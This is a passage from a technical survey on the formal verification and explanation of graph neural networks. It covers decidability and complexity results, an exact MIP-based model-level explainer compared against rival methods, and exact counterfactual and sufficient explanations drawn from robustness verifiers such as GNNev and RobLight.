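Their proof uses a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Each tile has one word on top and another below. The player must arrange tiles so that both rows spell the same text, and may use each tile any number of times. In their example, the tiles are aab over aa, b over abb, and ba over bb. Playing the first, third, first and second tiles gives aabbaaabb in both rows. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

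Sälzer and Lange convert each set of tiles into a GNN. A graph represents a solution as two chains of nodes, one for the letters in each row, with edges between the chains where tiles begin. The message-passing layer checks each node and its neighbours for errors, and sum pooling adds the errors up. The GNN therefore outputs 0 only for graphs that encode a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether some graph gives 0 could decide whether the tiles have a solution, which no algorithm can do for every set of tiles. A small change to the proof shows that no algorithm can decide for every GNN whether it assigns all graphs to the same class.

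In *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) study the problem of deciding whether a GNN accepts some node of some graph, where features are 0 or 1 and the graph can be any size. They show that the problem's difficulty depends heavily on the activation function. For ordinary ReLU on undirected graphs, no algorithm can solve it, even if the network has no pooling layer. If ReLU is truncated so that it never exceeds 1, and nodes receive messages only from their neighbours, the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can then solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

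Truncation helps because it limits each unit to finitely many possible values. If each neighbour contributes ⅓, a truncated unit can output only 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, however many neighbours the node has. An ordinary ReLU unit can output any multiple of ⅓, so its output can grow without limit as the number of neighbours increases. Adding a sum over all nodes makes the problem undecidable again for undirected graphs, even with truncation.

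These impossibility results assume exact arithmetic, but real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) covers such networks when they have no sum over all nodes. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues add that sum in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) and find that the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete, which makes it decidable but provably harder than any problem in NP.

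The problem is decidable, even with exact arithmetic, if there is a limit on how many neighbours each node can have. Sälzer and Lange prove this for GNNs that classify single nodes. For example, a GNN with two message-passing layers uses information from at most two steps away, so if each node has at most four neighbours, a tree of at most 17 nodes can represent everything that affects the prediction. There are finitely many such trees, and on each of them the GNN is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network, which existing algorithms can check.

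Fixing the number of nodes does the same for GNNs that classify whole graphs. With eight nodes there are 2²⁸ adjacency matrices, and each turns the GNN into an ordinary network whose only inputs are the node features. Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that limiting the number of nodes makes the problem NP-complete for their networks with fixed-length numbers. This is much easier than NEXPTIME-complete, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed graph. The problem is still hard in practice, as their prototype verifier for graphs of limited size showed.

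For continuous features, a user could also combine enumeration with mixed-integer programming by solving a separate program for each of the 11,117 connected graphs on eight nodes, instead of one program with unknown edges. These programs would need no edge variables or product constraints, and their ranges would be tighter because the graph is known. No published comparison of the two approaches appears to exist.

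## Whether the optimal graph is a good explanation

A proof that a graph is optimal does not show that a person will learn from it how the network classifies ordinary inputs. The main evidence on that question is Gaines and colleagues' experimental comparison of MIPExplainer with five other methods.

### Do repeated runs agree?

The experiments used Shapes, the cyclic and acyclic graphs, MUTAG, NCI1, REDDIT-BINARY and IMDB-BINARY, a set of actor networks from action and romance films. The trained networks' test accuracy ranged from 72% on IMDB-BINARY to 100% on the cyclic and acyclic graphs. The rival methods were XGNN, GNNInterpreter, PAGE, D4Explainer and KnowGNN, which learns probabilities for a graph's features and trains a second network to mask edges. The researchers ran each method five times for each class at each size from five to eight nodes. They kept the rival methods' default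 settings where possible, but raised XGNN's reward for adding edges because by default it often stopped after placing a single node.

Gaines and colleagues measured stability by graph edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of nodes and edges that turns one graph into another. The score is the average distance over the ten pairs formed by five runs. If four runs return the same graph and the fifth returns one two edits away, the score is 0.8. The table gives scores averaged over the four sizes, and lower scores mean more agreement.

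| Class | MIPExplainer | GNNInterpreter | XGNN | PAGE | D4Explainer | KnowGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Lollipop | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Star | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Wheel | 0.75 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Acyclic | 0.15 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Cyclic | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Mutagen | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
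| Non-mutagen | 3.1 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| NCI1, active | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| NCI1, non-active | 0.5 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 3.3 |

MIPExplainer has the lowest or joint lowest score in 10 of the 14 classes, counting the four from Reddit and IMDB. Its worst result is for active NCI1 compounds, where all five other methods are more stable. Every NCI1 run hit the two-hour limit, so these graphs are only the best the solver had found by then. The paper names NCI1 as the only exception, but in its table PAGE is also more stable on the acyclic, non-mutagen and romance classes.

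### Stable answers that explain nothing

A program that returned a triangle for every network would get a stability score of 0.0, and so would GNNInterpreter if the user fixed its random seed. Gaines and colleagues accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient, and PAGE's result for stars shows why. PAGE returned the same structure every time, but that structure occurs in graphs from every class, and further tuning did not change it. The network gave the structure a star logit of 8.3 and logits below −23 for lollipops, wheels and grids, so a comparison with those three shapes would not have revealed the problem either.

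A more basic test is whether the network assigns an explanation to the class it is meant to explain. The next table gives the average margins for a limit of eight nodes, calculated from the reported logits. A negative value means the network favoured the other class on average.

| Class | MIPExplainer | GNNInterpreter | XGNN | PAGE | D4Explainer | KnowGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | 25.2 | −10.7 | −13.8 | 20.9 | −18.8 | 10.7 |
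| Cyclic | 36.1 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 4.8 | 14.7 | −11.1 |
| Mutagen | 93.1 | 62.7 | 7.3 | −12.9 | −6.7 | −9.7 |
| Non-mutagen | 15.6 | −18.8 | −28.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 | 9.8 |

Every competing method fails this test for at least one class. KnowGNN always returned graphs without cycles, even for the cyclic class, and D4Explainer always returned graphs with cycles. PAGE was very stable on mutagens, but it returned chains of carbon atoms that the network classifies as non-mutagenic. These failures support the case for exact optimisation.

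PAGE has a slightly larger margin than MIPExplainer for non-mutagens. PAGE's logits are the same at every size limit, so it probably returned the same graph each time, with at most five atoms, whereas MIPExplainer had to use all eight.

### Why proved optima can differ

Two different graphs can have exactly the same margin. For example, a prism graph has six nodes, arranged as two triangles with matching corners joined. Another six-node graph has two groups of three nodes, with each node joined to all three in the other group. Every node in both graphs has three neighbours, so if all nodes start with the same feature, they all receive the same messages in every layer, and the network gives both graphs identical logits. If both graphs were optimal, a solver could return either one with a valid proof, and two runs could produce explanations that are four edits apart.

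Gaines and colleagues attribute the small differences between their runs to such ties. That explanation does not fit the six-node acyclic graphs, whose margins differ, as noted earlier. The edit distances have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49, which is possible only if three runs returned one graph, two returned another, and the two graphs differ by a single edit. Both graphs are connected and have six nodes, so one must have an extra edge, which creates a cycle. At least two of the five runs therefore explained "acyclic" with a graph that contains a cycle.

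The eight-node wheels are harder to judge. Their wheel logit had a standard deviation of 5.1 across runs, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 for the logits of the other three shapes. A tie would require the logit for random graphs, which the paper omits, to be the largest of the other logits and to rise and fall with the wheel logit.

### What the graphs looked like

On Shapes, Gaines and colleagues recognised features of the target class in every MIPExplainer graph. The stars had some extra edges between their outer nodes, and some lollipops had cycles in place of tails. The training data may explain both, since each graph had up to 20% more edges added at random. On Reddit, the discussion graphs were dense and the question-and-answer graphs were more like trees, which fits a forum where many people reply to one person's question.

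The best cyclic graph was always the complete graph, which has as many cycles as possible, and the paper describes the acyclic explanation as a star. A network of this design cannot detect cycles in general, though someone who saw this pair would probably conclude that it does. The network has two message-passing layers, so in a long path every node except the two at each end gets the same final features as a node on a ring. It then averages over all nodes, so the logits for a path approach those for a ring as the path gets longer. If the network classifies rings as cyclic, it must also classify every sufficiently long path as cyclic.

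The test set, whose graphs have about 28 nodes on average, did not expose this error. The network must be using something correlated with cycles in the data, such as the number of neighbours per node. A complete graph has the most cycles and the most neighbours per node, so the optimal graph is consistent with both explanations, and a reader who knows the name of the class will tend to assume, wrongly, that the network detects cycles.

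The same difficulty affects all the visual judgements in the study. The researchers knew the right answer when they looked at the graphs, and they did not test whether anyone else could name the class from the explanation.

### The impossible molecule

For mutagens, MIPExplainer returned a complete graph of carbon atoms at every size. In the eight-atom graph, each carbon has seven neighbours, but carbon can form at most four bonds. The graphs for non-mutagens are no more realistic. They place a bromine atom between every two carbons, although bromine normally forms one bond and appears in only two of the 188 MUTAG compounds.

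One reading is that the search reached a graph for which the network's output is meaningless. MUTAG compounds have about 1.1 bonds per atom on average, while the complete graph on eight atoms has 3.5. No chemist will submit a molecule like this, so the network's response to it may be unrelated to how it classifies real compounds. Yue and colleagues take this view of such graphs in general. They show two explanations for the non-mutagen class, one nearly complete and one nearly a single chain, both with a probability of almost 100%, and call them invalid because the user learns nothing from them. Both graphs have a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the class average in the network's internal features, so a similarity penalty like GNNInterpreter's would not have excluded them.

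On the other reading, the graph accurately shows how the network extrapolates. The reported margins for five to eight carbon atoms are 30.5, 48.1, 68.9 and 93.1, all close to 1.9 × (n − 1)² for n atoms. One would expect the square from a network that twice adds up the features of n − 1 identical neighbours. The network has evidently learned that carbon atoms with more carbon neighbours indicate a mutagen, and nothing in its design stops the score from rising once the number of neighbours passes four.

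This rule has some basis in chemistry. Mutagens tend to have more fused carbon rings, and an atom shared by two rings has three neighbours in the rings instead of two. None of the rival methods' mutagen graphs contained a carbon ring.

The margins grow regularly, which supports the second reading as an account of the network. This does not show whether the same behavior determines the network's predictions on real molecules.

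### What constraints would settle

A natural next experiment is to add chemical rules and solve again. A simple rule limits each atom's neighbours to its usual valence:

neighbours of atom i ≤ 4 × carbon + 3 × nitrogen + 2 × oxygen + 1 × halogen

The element names stand for the binary variables that record the atom's type, so the rule is linear. It permits a nitro group, whose nitrogen has three neighbours, and forbids bromine between two carbons.

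Even without running the solver, we know that the best eight-atom margin under the rule is between 30.5 and the unrestricted maximum of 93.1. The lower bound comes from splitting eight carbon atoms into two groups of four and bonding each atom to all four in the other group. Every atom then has four identical neighbours, as in the complete graph on five atoms. Mean pooling does not depend on the number of atoms, so the network gives both graphs the same margin, 30.5.

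That arrangement still has 16 bonds, far more than a typical molecule of its size, so the number of bonds may need a limit too. Yue and colleagues accept only graphs whose ratio of edges to nodes is within three standard deviations of the class average. For non-mutagens the range is 0.99 to 1.25, which allows eight to ten bonds for eight atoms. Because MIPExplainer fixes the number of nodes, this limit is also a linear constraint. It suits whole molecules better than fragments, since it would reject a nitro group on its own, which has only two bonds for three atoms.

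If the solver returned fused carbon rings under these limits, the complete graph would be an exaggerated form of something the network uses on real compounds. If it returned an unrelated structure whose margin was similar to that of the rings, the complete graph would be a poor guide to ordinary predictions, though still a useful warning to anyone who uses the network to design molecules.

Another way to stay close to the data is to learn what realistic graphs look like. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2025) trains graph generators on the same data as the GNN, usually for graphs of 10 to 15 nodes. The method discards any graph that joins node types in a way the dataset does not allow, then keeps the remaining graph with the highest class probability. This makes strange explanations less likely, but it cannot show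 how the GNN behaves on graphs the generator never produces, and it gives no upper bound.

Das and Heindorf also score the network's confidence in an explanation separately from how well the explanation matches known structure in the data. This is useful because an explanation can match the data without reflecting what the network relies on.

### Boundary graphs and pairs

The boundary objective produced some graphs that are easy to interpret. The graph between cyclic and acyclic had one densely connected half and one half without cycles. The graph between wheel and grid had a lattice-like part and an outer ring. The one between star and lollipop had a sparse part and a dense part, although the dense part looked like two stars. Gaines and colleagues could not relate the graph between lollipop and wheel to either shape.

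The pairs of similar graphs give more specific explanations, because the reader only has to interpret the changed edges. With up to three changes allowed, the search for grids added edges until the graph consisted entirely of four-node cycles. For wheels, it added a rim to something like a noisy star. For stars, it removed edges from the nodes with the fewest neighbours, leaving them attached mainly to the centre. For lollipops, it removed star features instead of adding lollipop ones.

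Gaines and colleagues then required the network to assign the higher-scoring graph to the target class and allowed four changes. They expected this to make the graphs more recognisable, but it made them less so. Most of the changed edges still had the same interpretation as before, which suggests that the changes are more informative than the graphs around them. But the evidence is thin, since it consists of a few drawings for one synthetic dataset.

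### When the deciding pattern is not the best graph

A pattern can determine nearly every prediction without having the highest score on its own. Yue and colleagues studied a network trained on graphs of more than 50 nodes, each made by attaching one of four small motifs to a random background. The motif determines the class. The network classified at least 99% of each class correctly, but after the researchers removed the motifs, its accuracy fell to 0.17% for one class and zero for the other three.

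Yue and colleagues then deleted nodes step by step from the original graphs, guided by the network's predictions. The motifs remained, but even the most aggressive settings never reduced a graph to its motif alone. They infer that the motifs are the most important patterns but do not maximise the class probability. The network also represents an isolated motif quite differently from the graphs it came from.

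Their deletion procedure is a heuristic, so it may have missed the motif. An exact search could check this by comparing the margin of a five-node motif with the best margin at that size. If the motif's margin were much smaller, the optimal graph would not show what decides this network's predictions.

### Classes with several patterns

A single graph is also a poor summary of a class that can be identified by any of several patterns. In the synthetic dataset BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains a house and a wheel, a house and a grid, or a wheel and a grid. The graph with the largest margin might show only one of these pairs, and a reader would not learn about the other two.

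Rule-based methods can express such alternatives directly. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) records which local structures occur in each training graph and how the network responds to them, then fits a decision tree to predict the network's output. On BAMultiShapes, a tree of depth 5 recovered two of the three pairs, and a tree of depth 10 recovered the full rule. The rules' predictions matched the network's on 83% of test graphs in BAMultiShapes and 81% in Mutagenicity, a larger collection of compounds than MUTAG.

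Some classes depend on the absence of certain structures. Gaines and colleagues suggest that every method did badly on non-mutagens because these may have no distinctive feature except the absence of mutagenic ones. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, tested the value of such evidence with TreeX, which rebuilds the network's logits from weighted rules. When they removed all rules about absent structures, the average error in the logits rose from 1.2 to 6.7 on Mutagenicity and from 2.3 to 9.6 on NCI1. A single optimal graph cannot show that an absence matters, but comparing a graph with and without a structure can, if adding the structure lowers the margin.

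Agreement with the network is also a flawed measure, because a method can score 50% with rules that match no molecule. GraphTrail, an earlier rule-based method, got exactly this score on a collection of molecules called BBBP, although none of the structures in its rules was a valid chemical fragment from the data. Because no molecule contained these structures, the rules put every molecule in the default class, which is right for one of the two classes. The complete carbon graph, used as a rule for recognising mutagens, would also put every molecule in the default class. For this reason, Geng and colleagues also report how many of a method's structures are valid and how many graphs the valid ones explain.

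Rules do not replace a proof of optimality. TreeX's rules matched the network's predictions on only 74% of NCI1 test graphs, and there is no bound on their error outside the test set. But rules can describe how the network classifies most of the data, whereas the optimal graph is an extreme case that may not occur in the data.

### Checks on an optimal graph

A user can learn more by solving for several graph sizes than for one. If a ring appears at six, seven and eight nodes, the network probably responds to rings. If the answer changes completely with each added node, the size limit may be affecting it. When the margin keeps growing with the number of neighbours, as it does for carbon, the solver will add every possible edge at any size, so a constant pattern is weaker evidence.

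Listing the near-optimal graphs shows which features are essential. On eight-atom non-mutagens, MIPExplainer's five runs returned graphs that were 9.6 edits apart on average, yet their margins averaged 15.6 with a standard deviation of at most about 0.25. None of these runs finished, but they show that very different graphs can score almost the same. Any feature that appears in only one of these graphs is a poor candidate for what defines the class.

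For Shapes, the brute-force check described earlier produces this list. For molecules, the user can fix a suspected pattern and have the solver optimize the rest of the graph. Comparing the best graph that contains a nitro group with the best graph that contains no nitrogen would show how much the network's highest scores depend on that group.

The pattern also needs testing on real inputs. Two simple measures are confidence, the share of pattern-containing graphs that the network assigns to the class, and lift, which divides confidence by the share of all graphs assigned to the class. *ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) uses both to judge rules about a GNN for finding the largest complete subgraph in a graph. Its eight best rules had a median confidence of 0.49 and a median lift of 2.42, so a typical rule was right about half the time, more than twice the rate expected by chance.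 Neither measure is defined for the complete graph on eight carbon atoms, because no molecule contains it.

High confidence may still reflect a coincidence in the data, so the user should remove the pattern from real graphs and see whether the predictions change. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, applied a test of this kind to ProtGNN and PGIB, two networks that learn typical examples of each class during training. They hid either the most important examples or everything else, and compared how much the probability of the correct class fell. On MUTAG, hiding everything else usually lowered the probability slightly more for ProtGNN. For PGIB, it lowered the probability by about 20 percentage points more, so the network did not rely most on the supposedly important examples.

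Liu, Ma and colleagues hid the examples inside the network because finding a pattern in every graph is NP-hard in general. But a direct search is practical here, since the patterns have five to eight atoms and the molecules about 18. The user can delete the pattern's bonds wherever it occurs, and delete the same number of bonds at random from other copies of the same molecules. If the margin falls about as much both times, the drop probably came from the damage to the molecules and not from the loss of the pattern.

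## Explaining a single prediction with the same encoding

A chemist may want to know why a network classified a particular compound as mutagenic. The best graph for the class gives little information about that compound, but the constraints that describe the network can also be used to explain this prediction. The edge variables remain, an extra constraint keeps the graph close to the given one, and the solver searches for the nearby graph with the lowest margin.

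### The worst-case margin

Let G₀ be the given graph and t the class that the network assigns to it. The worst-case margin under a budget of k edge changes is:

M(k) = min m(G), over all graphs G that differ from G₀ in at most k edges

If M(k) is positive, the network's prediction on this graph is robust to any set of k or fewer changes. If it is negative, the network classifies the minimising graph differently from the original.

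The budget is a linear constraint. An edge of G₀ has changed if its variable aᵢⱼ is 0, and an absent edge has changed if its variable is 1, so:

(sum of 1 − aᵢⱼ over the edges of G₀) + (sum of aᵢⱼ over the absent edges) ≤ k

The program must leave out the numbering rules, because the nodes of G₀ already have numbers and the rules could exclude some nearby graphs. It also needs the binary variables for the largest rival logit, since it minimises the margin. Hojny and colleagues avoid these variables by minimising fₜ − f_c in a separate program for each rival class c. M(k) is the smallest of these minima.

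The definition also covers networks that classify single nodes, such as the papers in a citation network. With three message-passing layers, only nodes within three steps of the target can affect its prediction. Deleting edges never brings in new nodes, so the program has to include only this neighbourhood. Adding edges could bring in any of the thousands of other nodes, which is why most tests on citation networks allow only deletions.

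Suppose a target node's margin is the sum of its neighbours' values minus 1.5. The node has three neighbours, A with value 2 and B and C with value 1 each, so its margin is 2.5. If the budget allows only deletions, the worst single change is to delete the edge to A, so M(1) = 0.5. Deleting a second edge gives M(2) = −0.5. If there is also a node D with value −3 and the budget allows additions, joining D to the target gives M(1) = −0.5.

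### The smallest counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. To find one, the solver swaps the objective and the constraint:

minimise the number of changed edges
subject to m(G) ≤ −ε

Here ε is a small positive constant that excludes ties. The earlier search for pairs of similar graphs optimized over both graphs. This program fixes one of them, so it needs only one copy of the network.

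In the example with deletions only, the smallest counterfactual has two edits, which remove A and either B or C. The proof that M(1) is positive already showed that one edit is not enough. In general, a proof of robustness to k edits means that every counterfactual has at least k + 1 edits. Any known counterfactual gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and if the two limits are equal, that size is known exactly. A solver that runs out of time still gives a lower limit. If its lower bound on the number of edits is 2.3, every counterfactual needs at least three.

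Most counterfactual methods for GNNs give only an upper limit on the number of edits needed to change a prediction. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes one of the first, which uses gradients to find a small change to the graph. *COMBINEX* (2025) minimises a loss with separate terms for changing the class, limiting edge changes and limiting changes to node features. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also uses gradients, and can add edges as well as remove them. If one of these methods returns a counterfactual with three edits, an exact verifier can show whether two would have been enough.

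### Sufficient explanations

Unlike a counterfactual, which shows what would change the prediction, a sufficient explanation shows what guarantees it. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) define a sufficient explanation as a set of input features that, when fixed at their current values, keep the prediction the same for any values of the other features within an allowed range.

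For graphs, the parts of the input can be edges. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), an explanation is a subgraph R of G₀ such that every graph that contains R and lies within G₀ gets the same prediction, and no smaller part of R has this property. In the example, the edge to A is such an explanation, because the margin is at least 0.5 whether or not the other two edges are present.

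This definition allows edges to be removed but not added. If the edge to D can also be added, the edge to A no longer guarantees the prediction, and every sufficient explanation must include the fact that D is not a neighbour, which a list of bonds alone cannot express.

A simple procedure finds a sufficient explanation with one call to an exact verifier per input part:

1. Start with the set of all parts, which is always sufficient.
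2. Take the next part and ask the verifier whether the prediction is still certain if this part, and every part dropped so far, may vary.
3. If the answer is yes, drop the part. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop once every part has had its turn.

One pass is enough. If dropping a part breaks the guarantee now, it would also break it later, when even fewer parts are fixed.

The order of the tests can affect the result. Here is the procedure on the example, with deletions only, starting with A:

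| Edge tested | Edges that stay fixed | Worst-case margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0.5 | Drop |
| B | C | −0.5 | Keep |
| C | B | −0.5 | Keep |

The result is the set of B and C. Neither can be dropped, but the set is not the smallest possible, because A alone is enough. Testing C, then B, then A would have found A alone. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls a set subset-minimal if nothing can be dropped from it, and cardinally-minimal if it has the smallest possible size.

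Finding a smallest set is believed to be much harder. According to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), finding a subset-minimal explanation takes a number of solver calls proportional to the number of parts, while finding a smallest one is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. At that level, even checking a proposed answer can require solving an NP-hard problem.

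*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) notes that the two kinds of explanation are dual, so counterfactuals can help with the search. A sufficient set must contain at least one edge from every counterfactual, since otherwise all the edges in some counterfactual would be free to change. Conversely, any set that contains an edge from every counterfactual is sufficient. The search can therefore keep a list of known counterfactuals, find the smallest set that overlaps with all of them, and pass it to the verifier. If the set is sufficient, no smaller sufficient set exists. If not, the verifier returns a new counterfactual to add to the list, and the search repeats. In the example, the list might start with the deletion of A and B. The set containing only B overlaps with it but fails the check, and the verifier returns the deletion of A and C. A is the only edge in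 both counterfactuals, so the next set to check contains only A.

Robustness proofs also reduce the number of calls to the verifier. If the network is robust to k deletions, the procedure can drop any k edges without a call.

### GNNev and its layer-by-layer search

The verifier GNNev, by Liu and colleagues, checks only whether the margin can fall to zero or below, which is enough to decide robustness without minimising the margin.

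GNNev encodes the last layer first and adds earlier layers only if the looser problem is inconclusive. For node classification, the first problem needs constraints only for the target node, and each added layer requires constraints for nodes one step further away. The solver keeps the cutting planes it has found. Only a solution to the complete program counts as a successful attack.

This saves time when the prediction is robust, because the proof may need only a few nodes. For a prediction that is not robust, GNNev always has to build the whole program, so the earlier rounds are extra work. On Cora with sum aggregation, Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with a version that encodes everything at once. GNNev was faster on 1,467 of the 1,943 robust nodes but on only 276 of the other 765.

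The main tests used three-layer networks with a limit of 300 seconds per task on one processor core. With sum aggregation and up to two deleted edges, GNNev solved all 2,708 tasks on Cora within 40 seconds each. On CiteSeer, another citation network, it solved all 3,312 within 120 seconds each, while SCIP-MPNN failed on five. GNNev averaged 5 seconds per task on Cora and 7 on CiteSeer, while SCIP-MPNN averaged 14 and 10.

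Classifying whole graphs is harder because every node affects the result. The table shows how many of the 600 ENZYMES graphs each verifier settled. For these comparisons, Liu and colleagues used the weaker test in SCIP-MPNN, which checks the predicted class against only one of the five other classes.

| Deletions allowed | SCIP-MPNN: settled | GNNev: settled | GNNev: proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
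| 1 | 572 | 600 | 582 |
| 2 | 491 | 495 | 399 |
| 5 | 35 | 152 | 43 |
| 10 | 20 | 210 | 9 |
| 50 | 20 | 544 | 2 |

GNNev has the most trouble with five deletions. One deletion leaves few graphs to rule out, and 50 allow so many successful attacks that one is easy to find. This makes it hard to find the smallest counterfactual of a protein graph, because the search has to cover the difficult middle range to prove that fewer edits are not enough.

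MUTAG has only two classes, so the weaker test covers the only alternative to the predicted class. With one deletion allowed, GNNev determined whether the prediction was robust for all 188 compounds, and found only six robust. For the other 182, the smallest counterfactual is a single deletion, although the network was right on 89% of its test compounds. This shows a chemist which individual bonds a prediction depends on. But Liu and colleagues point out that changing an edge easily produces an invalid molecule, so the network's prediction for the altered graph may have no chemical meaning.

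Changes to node features can be more realistic. One of Liu and colleagues' datasets lists 25 attributes of Amazon users, some of them fraudulent, including the length of the username. They sampled 1,000 users whom a network with mean aggregation classified correctly, and let GNNev change only this length, to any value from 1 to 10. The prediction changed for 29.1% of them, even though the network's test accuracy was 97.6%. These counterfactuals are easy to understand, and they show a weakness that a fraudster could exploit by choosing a username of a different length.

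### Exact counterfactuals from RobLight

RobLight, by Lu and colleagues, solves such problems without an integer-programming solver. At each step, it has fixed some edges as present or absent and left the rest open. It runs the network on the graph with those fixed edges, keeping the open ones as they are in the original. If the prediction changes, it has found an attack. If not, it computes ranges for the logits that hold for every choice of the open edges, and discards this part of the search if the ranges rule out a change of class. Otherwise it picks an open edge and tries it both present and absent, starting with the option that differs from the original graph.

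Much of RobLight's speed comes from reusing earlier calculations. Changing one edge affects two nodes in the first layer, their neighbours in the second, and so on, so RobLight updates only those nodes. Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks, one layer more than earlier tools could handle consistently. On Cora with sum aggregation, RobLight solved 10,826 of 10,832 tasks in an average of 0.2 seconds, while GNNev solved 8,122 in an average of 23 seconds.

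RobLight can also compute the robustness radius, the largest number of edits that never changes the prediction. Adding one gives the exact size of the smallest counterfactual. Lu and colleagues do not present their results as explanations, but their figures for deletions convert directly:

| Edges in the smallest counterfactual | Cora nodes | CiteSeer nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 521 |
| 2 | 349 | 206 |
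| 3 | 172 | 87 |
| 4 | 94 | 40 |
| 5 or more | 49 | 44 |
| No set of deletions is enough | 1,447 | 2,388 |
| Unsettled after 600 seconds | 17 | 26 |

Exact smallest counterfactuals for nonlinear GNNs therefore already exist, at least for node classification with deletions. But for over half of the Cora nodes and nearly three quarters of the CiteSeer nodes, no set of deletions changes the prediction, so an explanation would have to involve added edges or the words in the papers.

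Because RobLight produces no checkable certificate, a user has to trust its code as well as its arithmetic. Lu and colleagues left the Gurobi version of another verifier, SCIP-MPNN, out of their comparison because a bug can make it report that no attack exists when one does. In the procedure for sufficient explanations, such an error would drop an edge that the prediction depends on.

### Linear graph networks

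For simple graph convolution (SGC), one family of GNNs, a sufficient explanation can be found without a solver. SGC leaves out the activation functions between layers, so it averages features over each node's neighbourhood several times and then applies a single linear classifier. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses this structure to explain how such a network classifies papers.

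Each paper's features record which words it contains. Since the network is linear, each word in each nearby paper adds a fixed amount δ to the margin over a given rival class. The explanation is a set S of these word occurrences, and the others may disappear. The worst-case margin is then:

(sum of δ over S) + (sum of min(0, δ) over the other occurrences)

In the worst case, every free occurrence that supports the predicted class disappears and every one that opposes it stays. A set is sufficient if the worst-case margin is at least zero for every rival class. Each check is a short sum, so the deletion procedure takes time proportional to the square of the number of occurrences.

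With two classes, a quick way to find a smallest set is to keep occurrences with positive δ, largest first, until the margin reaches zero. This method picks A immediately in the earlier example, which is also linear. It fails with more classes because an occurrence may help against one rival class and hurt against another. Cavalcante and Rocha test the occurrences in a fixed order and guarantee only that none of those kept can be dropped.

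The explanations are exact but often long, so Cavalcante and Rocha summarise them with a decision tree. Its rules refer to words that appear in the explanation at a given distance from the paper being classified. The next table compares these rules with those of LogicXGNN on four datasets, including PubMed, a network of 19,717 papers, and BAShapes, a synthetic graph. Fidelity is the share of test nodes on which the rules give the same prediction as the graph neural network.

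| Dataset | Median explanation | Largest explanation | Fidelity (rules) | LogicXGNN: fidelity (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 2 | 31 | 100% (6) | 100% (4) |
| Cora | 32 | 2,426 | 90.7% (77) | 78.6% (318) |
| CiteSeer | 35 | 1,238 | 83.5% (72) | 76.6% (445) |
| PubMed | 292 | 45,288 | 99.9% (31) | 69.7% (153) |

The comparison makes the new rules look better than they are. To apply a rule to a paper, the user must first compute that paper's explanation, which requires knowing the network's predicted class. The explanation contains words because they support that class, so they partly reveal it. LogicXGNN was also designed mainly for classifying whole graphs. The guarantee of sufficiency covers the individual explanations, not the rules.

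Linearity limits what the network can learn. In an SGC, a word in a given neighbour contributes the same amount whatever other words are present. A ReLU network can learn that "cell" supports one class alongside "battery" and another alongside "tumour", but then the word has no fixed δ, so the formula fails.

The formula also requires a fixed graph. Deleting an edge changes the degrees, and therefore the weights of many neighbours, so even an SGC is not linear in its edges. Cavalcante and Rocha plan to explain other GNNs by first training an SGC to imitate them, but a proof about the SGC does not apply to the original network.

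### Faster proofs on ordinary networks

Research on sufficient explanations is more advanced for ordinary networks, especially image classifiers, where the parts are pixels. A small image has hundreds of pixels, and each call to an exact verifier can be slow, so researchers have tried to speed up the calls and to drop many pixels at once.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each call needs by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range of scores for each class that always contains the original network's score, so any set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the method runs the image that caused the failure through the original network. If the original network's prediction also changes, the pixel stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the method splits some merged neurons and repeats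 the check.

This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that rely on sampling. At most 25% of these explanations were sufficient on any of the three datasets, and on one dataset none of the SIS explanations were sufficient.

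*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) drops many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately cannot justify this, just as in the earlier example either the edge to A or the edge to B can be dropped, but not both. FAME uses linear bounds on the network to calculate how much each pixel could lower the margin at worst. It can safely drop any group whose total worst-case reduction fits within the margin. Dropping pixels narrows the remaining problem, so FAME then recalculates the bounds and looks for another group.

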